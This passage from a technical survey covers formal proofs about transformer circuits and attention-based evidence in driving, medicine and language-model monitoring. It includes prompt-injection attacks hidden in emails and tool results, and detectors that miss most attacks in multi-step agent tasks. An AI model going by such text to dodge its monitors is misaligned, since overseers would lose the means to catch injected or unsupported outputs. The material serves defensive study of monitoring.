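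On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next. The leftover noise is therefore about a quarter of that gap, but the limit that takes the least compute allows for noise six times the gap. A proof that uses this limit can't rule out that the head prefers 35 to 40. Gross and colleagues still call the limit usable. When they kept only the strongest pattern in each of the four matrices, the limit on the error became so large that the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

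This happened within one head, and a deeper model would pass the errors on to further layers, much as the Lipschitz bounds for whole transformers grew with every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise cancels out, and that better interpretability therefore wouldn't solve the problem. They mention replacing worst-case limits with estimates of what typically happens, which might be accurate but would no longer be guarantees.

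### Proofs from learned features

Every new model and task needed its own handwritten proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that researchers have since written such proofs for models that do modular addition and related operations, and proposes using crosscoders to automate the work. A crosscoder is a network that learns one set of features from several layers of a model at once. For each input, it finds a few active features and uses them to reconstruct the vectors at every layer. One general recipe could then turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on.

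Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a limit on the distance between the true vector after layer $l$ and its reconstruction. If the layer has Lipschitz constant $K_l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

is a valid limit, where $\tau_l$ bounds the difference between what the layer would output from the previous reconstruction and the next reconstruction. Suppose the first reconstruction is perfect, every $K_l$ is 3 and every $\tau_l$ is 0.1. The limits after four layers are then 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0, so the last is forty times the error that any single layer adds.

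To calculate $\tau_l$ with little compute, the proof treats features separately, even though they interact. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron that sets negative numbers to zero. The neuron outputs 1, but it would output 3 with the larger feature alone, so ignoring the other feature causes an error of 2. The paper uses this error to measure how strongly features interact, and adds a penalty that trains crosscoders to have one feature dominate each neuron.

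The researchers tested this on a four-layer model that writes children's stories. In one of its feed-forward layers, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. Stronger penalties made the full reconstruction worse. In an automated test, the features were about as easy to describe as before.

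According to the paper, the bounds are informative for single feed-forward layers but exclude nothing for the full network, so they give no useful guarantee for the whole model. The paper's treatment of attention is also unfinished. It splits each attention score into parts from average queries and keys and parts from the features of the particular text. In the example shown, one pair of features affects the score far more than any other, so a short list of pairs might be enough to describe where a head attends. The OV circuit and layer normalisation still have no such treatment. The recipe also needs a Lipschitz constant for every layer, which for attention is finite only on bounded inputs and is often very large.

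### Building a circuit that can be checked

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changes the model to make exact proof easy. Somani starts with a model the size of GPT-2 small, trained with sparsemax instead of softmax and with LeakyReLU as the replacement function in the feed-forward layers. Sparsemax subtracts one number from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the rest add up to one. For example, scores of 1.5, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a constant. Both functions consist of straight pieces, so a solver can handle them case by case without approximating any curves.

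Layer normalisation has no such form because it involves a square root and division. Somani first tried replacing it with a piecewise-linear operation, but this raised the loss by 0.184 at GPT-2 scale. In a small model retrained with the same design, the solver also could not settle robustness for half of the inputs. Gradually replacing all 25 normalisation steps with fixed scaling worked much better. After 5,000 steps of further training, the loss was only 0.0087 higher than before the removal. It was 0.072 higher than the ordinary GPT-2 baseline, mostly because of sparsemax.

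Queries still had to be multiplied by keys, which makes the exact problem hard for a single head. Somani therefore replaces selected heads with program heads. A program head keeps learned matrices for what it reads and writes, but it chooses where to attend by a short rule about token identities and positions, such as "the most recent quotation mark" (an invented example). Its attention weights are therefore constants for any given prompt, and its output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

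To decide which heads to replace, Somani searched the modified model for small circuits that handle either of two tasks: closing a quotation with the matching mark, and closing a bracket with the matching bracket. In each round, Somani chose circuits using earlier prompts and tested them on new ones.

| Round | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
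| 2 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 3 | 512 | 511, with 17 connections | 512, with 340 connections and all 144 heads |

The bracket circuit was perfect only once it included every head in the model, so it no longer narrowed the behaviour down to particular heads. The bracket behaviour seems to be spread much more widely across the model than the quote behaviour. A difference in difficulty doesn't explain this, since both tasks require finding the opening mark and copying its type. The quote circuit's single error also shows that near-perfect agreement proves little, since earlier quote circuits had passed two fresh tests without any errors.

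Somani then built an exact quote circuit instead of looking for one. He replaced two heads with programs and trained the whole model further until it answered all 1,280 prompts from the last round correctly. But removing both programs no longer changed the model's decisions. An audit found that, before this training, the model already answered 1,256 of the prompts correctly with both original heads removed. It already had a backup route, as GPT-2 has for indirect objects, and training had only extended that route to the other 24 prompts.

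The final version freezes everything except the program heads' value and output matrices. Removing those heads also removes everything training changed, so training can't have created a new path that bypasses them. The model again got all 1,280 prompts right. One program head was unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections: from the token vectors to the first feed-forward layer, from there to one program head in the eighth layer, and from that head to the output.

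### What the certificate covers

Somani proved four properties of this circuit, with the rest of the model removed, for 1,280 fixed prompts.

| Property | Claim |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit chooses the same closing mark as a short reference program |
| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same choice |
| Necessity | For each connection, there are prompts on which deleting it changes the choice |
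| Robustness | No change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the final residual stream vector changes the choice |

Equivalence compares only two tokens, the single and the double quotation mark, so the circuit could pass even if it gave some other token a higher probability than both. Invariance adds little, because it follows from equivalence if the reference program ignores the same content. It does, however, directly check that the irrelevant words never affect the choice.

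Deleting any one of the connections changes the circuit's choice on 640 prompts, exactly half. This is expected because the connections form a single chain, so removing one stops all information about the opening mark from reaching the output. The circuit then makes the same choice for every prompt and is right for only one kind of quotation. The result shows only that the circuit needs each connection, and the backup route suggests that the complete model can usually do without it.

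Robustness is the only property that covers infinitely many cases. Without a final normalisation, the two logits are linear functions of the final vector. If the right mark leads by $m$, and $u$ and $u'$ are the output matrix's columns for the two marks, the choice is safe for every change smaller than

$$\rho = \frac{m}{\lVert u - u' \rVert_1}$$

in each entry, where the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the columns. A lead of 0.6 and a denominator of 30, for example, give a radius of 0.02. The smallest radius over the 1,280 prompts was 0.0151. The perturbed vector comes after all the attention and feed-forward layers, so this says nothing about a changed word or an error in an earlier layer.

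The whole check took 67 seconds. For each prompt, the program head's choice and the sign of every LeakyReLU input are known, so the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions and the solver doesn't need to search. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare its choices with the program's. The exact calculation adds the robustness radii and avoids rounding error, though only for an exported copy of the circuit.

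A solver is more useful for testing a proposed explanation that might be wrong. In a separate experiment, Somani trained small networks to imitate circuits from Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, then looked for programs that described them. A program for the quote task matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a short sequence on which the program and the circuit disagreed: a double quotation mark with an exclamation mark on either side. The program for the bracket task passed the check on its whole set of abstract inputs.

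### Explaining a model or changing it

Somani states that the certificate applies to a modified model. It doesn't show that the original attention heads follow the program, or that the unmodified model contains a three-connection circuit. It also doesn't extend to other prompts, and the circuit fails on an input the solver found outside the set. No bracket circuit has a certificate at this scale.

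How serious this is depends on which model people will use. An auditor examining someone else's model needs an explanation of the original, so a proof about a rebuilt version is weak evidence. A developer could deploy the rebuilt version, and the certificate would then at least concern the weights in use. However, the complete model also has components outside the circuit. Somani tested it on the 1,280 prompts and found that it chose correctly, but did not prove that those components never override the circuit on other prompts.

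The changes also made the model worse at predicting text. By the reported losses, perplexity on web text rose 11 per cent, from about 23.0 for the ordinary baseline to 25.6 for the final model, and Somani ran no broader tests of ability. Gross and colleagues' approach leaves the model unchanged and covers every possible input, whereas Somani's covers a list of inputs. But the accuracy it guarantees is well below the true accuracy even for a model with one head and no feed-forward layer, and the crosscoder results suggest that errors in deeper models would leave no meaningful guarantee.

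Developers can use different approaches for different purposes. Removing layer normalisation did little harm and simplifies both kinds of proof, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* suggests it as a way around a step the paper leaves unsolved. Program heads are harder to justify as a general method, because each one needs an exact rule for the behaviour, which a developer can often run as ordinary code outside the model. They make more sense when the rule covers only one step of a longer computation, such as finding the opening mark, and the network has to do the rest. The only informative guarantees about a model's answers in these three papers concern finding the largest number and choosing a closing mark, both of which a few lines of code can do.

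## Attention as evidence in driving, medicine and the monitoring of language models

A developer who wants to use a transformer in a car or a hospital needs more evidence than current proofs can give, and presents that evidence in an assurance case. In it, the developer makes claims about the system, gives evidence for each, and responds to possible defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. For example, the developer might claim that a car steers by the lane markings and offer as evidence a heat map that highlights them. One defeater is that the car might steer the same way without the markings. An engineer can test this by covering the markings in the image and checking whether the steering changes.

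Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a design fault produces an error while the system runs, and the error becomes a failure if nothing corrects it. Engineers can use attention during development to look for faults. A monitor can use it to detect errors in the running system, and a person can use it to check or investigate a single decision. These uses support different claims and need different evidence.

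| Use | Claim | Evidence needed | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one decision | These parts of the input led to this output | Changing those parts changes the output as expected | Something outside the highlighted parts also mattered |
| Detecting errors | The monitor catches a stated share of errors, with a stated rate of false alarms | Labelled cases from the intended use, run on the deployed model | Real inputs differ from the test cases |
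| Debugging | The repaired model makes fewer errors | New tests of the repaired model | The repair caused errors that the tests don't cover |

### Which parts of the road affect the steering

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested whether the regions a driving network attends to affect its steering. A convolutional network turned each camera image into a grid of 200 vectors, and a recurrent network gave each vector a softmax weight before predicting how sharply to turn. The data came from about 16 hours of driving, mostly on highways in clear daylight. Attention did not make the steering less accurate. On one dataset, the average error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, compared with 2.54 and 2.58 degrees for two networks without it.

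Kim and Canny split each heat map into regions by sampling 500 points in proportion to the attention weights, grouping nearby points and outlining each group. They then blacked out one region at a time in the camera image and measured how much worse the prediction became. On two datasets, 62 and 58 per cent of the regions were spurious, meaning that blacking them out had little effect on the prediction.

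Kim and Canny explain that the network has to attend to anything that could be relevant, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and that later layers can then filter out whatever is irrelevant. A spurious region therefore isn't necessarily a fault, but someone who reads the raw heat map as a list of reasons would be wrong about more than half of the regions.

The filtered map is better evidence because every remaining region has passed a test on the images in question, but the test can still miss regions that matter. If the left and right lane markings are each enough to steer by, blacking out either one changes little, and the filter could discard both. The filter also selects regions whose removal makes the prediction worse, so it would miss an advertisement that pulls the steering the wrong way, because removing the advertisement would improve the prediction. Such a region is what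 a safety engineer most needs to find. The test also skips regions that receive little attention.

Other driving networks have produced less useful maps. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added ordinary visual attention to ChauffeurNet, a network that plans a car's path, and got maps too vague to make the model easier to interpret. Mondal and Jagtap tried to avoid this problem in an image classifier by training a second, single-head attention layer to imitate the main model's predictions and using that layer's sharper map as the explanation. The map can mislead wherever the imitation is imperfect, and an engineer investigating an unusual error can't assume that the second layer made the same error for the same reason.

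In transformer-based driving models, attention mixes information between positions, so an engineer running the masking test has to mask the camera image itself instead of removing attention weights. If several cameras or earlier frames show the same pedestrian, the engineer has to mask the pedestrian in all of them. Kim and Canny's percentages can't be carried over to such a model.

A good explanation of one steering decision gives little evidence of how often the car will steer badly. The simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend are hard to build for a car, because a guard often needs AI itself to recognise other vehicles. They list explanations, independent backup systems and tightly restricted operating conditions among the ways to reduce how much the assurance case depends on the AI component.

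### Patient records and X-rays

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed an attention model for health records so that doctors could read its predictions directly. It predicts heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at earlier visits. One recurrent network gives each visit $j$ an attention weight $\alpha_j$. A second gives the visit a vector $\beta_j$ that scales each entry of its representation. The output layer is linear, so each recorded item has a definite contribution to the score. If $e_k$ is the learned vector for item $k$ and $w$ contains the output layer's parameters, the contribution is

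$$\alpha_j\; w \cdot (\beta_j \odot e_k).$$

The contribution has a sign, as in Lopardo and colleagues' one-layer classifier, so a doctor can see whether a diagnosis raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients and found it about as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network. It therefore avoids some of the problems with attention weights described earlier without losing much accuracy. But its contributions add up to the score only for the weights computed from the patient's actual record. Both of the networks that compute the weights read that record, so deleting a diagnosis would also change the weights, and the score might not fall by the stated contribution. A contribution also does not show what causes the disease. A heart drug can raise the predicted risk because doctors prescribe it to people with heart problems, even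 if it protects the patients who take it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations of an AI model's predictions improve doctors' decisions. In a randomised study, 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, including one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps computed from gradients rather than attention weights, but attention maps would look much the same to a doctor.

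| AI predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| From a standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The heat maps should have helped them notice that a biased model was using irrelevant parts of the image. Even with the maps, the biased model lowered their accuracy by nine points, and the two-point difference the maps made could be due to chance. The study used written cases, so results might differ with real patients. Still, it seriously undermines any claim that doctors will catch a model's mistakes because they can see which parts of an image it used. To support that claim for attention maps, a developer would need a similar trial in which some of the predictions are wrong.

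### Detecting statements that the source doesn't support

A detector doesn't need attention weights to explain anything. It only needs them to differ, on average, between good and bad outputs. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used them to find statements in a summary or an answer that the source text doesn't support. For each head, they computed the average attention weight on a source token, $a_{\text{source}}$, and on a token the model had already generated, $a_{\text{new}}$, and took the ratio

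$$\frac{a_{\text{source}}}{a_{\text{source}} + a_{\text{new}}} .$$

If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to 900 source tokens and 0.1 to 100 generated ones, both groups average 0.001 per token and the ratio is 0.5. A linear classifier combined the ratios of all 1,024 heads in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4o labelled the training examples, and its labels agreed with human judgement in 97 per cent of a sample of 70.

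These studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows results for detectors trained on questions and tested on summaries, or the reverse, alongside same-task results.

| Tested on | Passages marked in advance | Windows of eight tokens |
|---|---|---|
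| The same task | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| The other task | 0.82–0.85 | 0.66 |
| The other task, in a 13-billion-parameter model | 0.74–0.78 | about 0.60 |

In the first column, the detector is given the start and end of each supported or unsupported passage. A monitor in use doesn't have this information, so the second column is the relevant one for an assurance case. To apply the detector to the larger model, Chuang and colleagues also had to fit a linear map from its 1,600 heads to the smaller model's 1,024.

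The detector was more useful for choosing between alternatives. Chuang and colleagues had the model generate eight continuations at a time and kept the one with the best score. This raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent, again as judged by GPT-4o. A weakly predictive score can help here because a mistake only means choosing a worse continuation, whereas a mistake by a detector used as an alarm can let an unsupported statement through.

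Later tests of transfer have been less encouraging. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) reran the original classifiers on windows of eight tokens. Those trained on summaries scored 0.51 on questions, compared with 0.66 in the original paper, and retraining raised this only to 0.52. Those trained on questions and tested on summaries scored close to the original results. Matys and colleagues proposed a simpler feature, the total attention that each head gives to the source passage, which scored 0.66 and 0.71 in the two directions. They also point out that dilution lowers this total as the answer gets longer. The detector therefore needs to account for how much of the text so far is source passage, or it may classify a long answer as unsupported.

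Heads with the same number have different functions in different models. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, compared two models that both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and found a correlation of only 0.04 between their lookback ratios. When they trained detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth, those using lookback ratios averaged 0.52, which is close to chance. Their own monitor, which gives the same result however the heads within each layer are numbered, scored 0.69. A detector using only the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words scored 0.60. The monitor also uses these probabilities, which explain part of its advantage, and it scored 0.66 without them. It is the better design for new models, but a score of 0.69 would be weak evidence for a safety claim.

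A detector that does little can also get a good overall score. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues examined ReDeEP in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). ReDeEP combines attention with a measure of how much the feed-forward layers change the prediction. The table shows its results on one Llama 2 model.

| Task | Answers with unsupported statements | AUROC |
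|---|---|---|
| Turning data into text | 86% | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.58 |
| All tasks together | | 0.73 |

The overall score is higher than the score on any single task. Data-to-text answers contained far more unsupported statements than answers to the other tasks, so a detector can score well by recognising the task. A rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and no others scored 0.71. On questions from another dataset, ReDeEP scored 0.52. Dubanowska and colleagues found that other detectors based on the model's internal vectors were also close to chance on new data, so the problem isn't specific to attention.

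Long inputs can prevent a detector from running at all. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested ReDeEP on a new benchmark with longer source texts and found that it could not process 14 to 22 per cent of the responses. An assurance case has to treat these responses as unmonitored. Detectors of this kind also have less attention data to use in newer models with mostly linear layers.

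### Detecting instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection attack, text in an email or web page tells an assistant to do something its user never asked for. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that when such an attack succeeds, some heads shift attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. To find these heads, they used 30 invented sentences, each with and without a simple injected instruction. They kept only the heads whose attention to the real instruction fell far more than it normally varied, about 0.3 per cent of the heads in one Llama 3 model. Their detector averages these heads' attention to the user's instruction and raises an alarm when the average is too low. On two sets of short prompts, its AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for five open models.

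Hung and colleagues reported that the same heads worked across datasets, so users would not need to retrain the detector. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this finding on AI agents, which read their tools' results. They also tried AttnDA, a version that uses every head and weights each by how well it separates attacks from ordinary text. HiddenLayer, Kawasaki's employer, sponsored the work. The figures are averages over five models.

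| Test | Attention Tracker | AttnDA, trained on the invented sentences | AttnDA, trained on similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Emails to an assistant | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Results from single tools | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Tasks with several steps | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The original result held on short prompts but not on multi-step tasks, where the tool results are long and structured. In these tasks, 42 per cent of one model's heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention during attacks, whereas the original method assumes a smaller share. Training AttnDA on similar cases helped a lot, but it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on these tasks when trained on data from one of the other tests.

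The last row is based on only 51 examples, some of which Kawasaki and Lee needed for training. A developer would need to test about 300 attacks without a miss to claim with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one attack in 100. Attackers also change their methods, so even that result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

### What the scores mean for a monitor in use

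A monitor's error rates depend on its alarm threshold, so AUROC alone does not give them. Someone also has to deal with every false alarm. If the threshold allows one false alarm per 100 good cases, and the scores of good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines the share of bad cases caught.

| Result | AUROC | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, short prompts | 0.97 | 63% |
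| Lookback Lens, marked passages, new task | 0.85 | 20% |
| LEMON, new models | 0.69 | 5% |
| Lookback Lens, windows, new task | 0.66 | 4% |
| Attention Tracker, tasks with several steps | 0.57 | 2% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, so a developer should measure the rates directly. But the calculation shows that an AUROC of 0.85 is much worse than it sounds. If 100 of 100,000 documents contain a hidden instruction, even a monitor with the best result in the table catches only 63 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 17 is real.

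Such a monitor could still be useful as a first filter that sends suspicious cases to a slower and more accurate check. The assurance case would then need the combined error rates of the two checks. The developer can't multiply their separate miss rates, because both may miss the same difficult cases. The slower check also can't catch anything the first filter lets through.

A monitor that reads the model's own attention needs little extra computation, but it is not independent of the model. An input that causes the model to err may also disturb the attention pattern that the monitor relies on. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards that differ from the system they protect, because the two are less likely to fail at the same time. Reading attention also takes some extra time and memory, because the fastest attention programs never store the full pattern. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured 6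 to 8 per cent more time per token on one model. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, storing the patterns for 2,048 tokens raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. They needed only the last row of each pattern, and they expect that a better program could avoid most of this increase.

### Debugging during development

Mondal and Jagtap note that engineers still use attention maps widely for debugging, despite doubts about whether the maps explain a model's predictions. This is reasonable, because a misleading map does less harm in debugging. Suppose a map suggests that a skin-cancer classifier attends to the ruler that doctors place beside a suspicious mole. The engineer can remove the rulers from the test images and see whether the predictions change. If they don't, the engineer has only lost some time. If they do, the changed predictions are evidence of the fault, and the assurance case can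 cite them without mentioning the map.

However, engineers can't cite the absence of suspicious attention maps as evidence that the model has no faults. They look at a few maps out of millions, and the model may depend on something that gets little attention. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) adds that a heat map may not satisfy the developers of a steering system. A map can show them that the model attended to a parked lorry, but they also need to know how it classified the lorry and why it steered towards it.

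### What regulators ask of explanations

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't mention attention weights or require any particular method of explanation.

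The Act mostly leaves the requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws for those industries. In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (2024) separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and other users need during operation. Explanations for users have to arrive in time and with a suitable amount of detail, and a heat map on a busy flight deck might not meet those requirements. Developers who follow *ISO/PAS 8800* (2024), an international specification for road vehicles, have to provide a safety argument supported by evidence. Neither document requires attention maps.

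A developer may therefore offer an attention map, but has to show that it does what the rule requires. For Article 14, that means testing whether the map helps the people overseeing the system interpret its output and notice its errors. The clinicians in the X-ray study mostly failed to notice the errors. For Article 86, a map of raw weights is a poor choice because attention weights have no sign, so the map can't show someone refused a loan which facts counted against them. Signed contributions like RETAIN's come closer to showing this, provided the developer has checked that changing those facts would change the decision.
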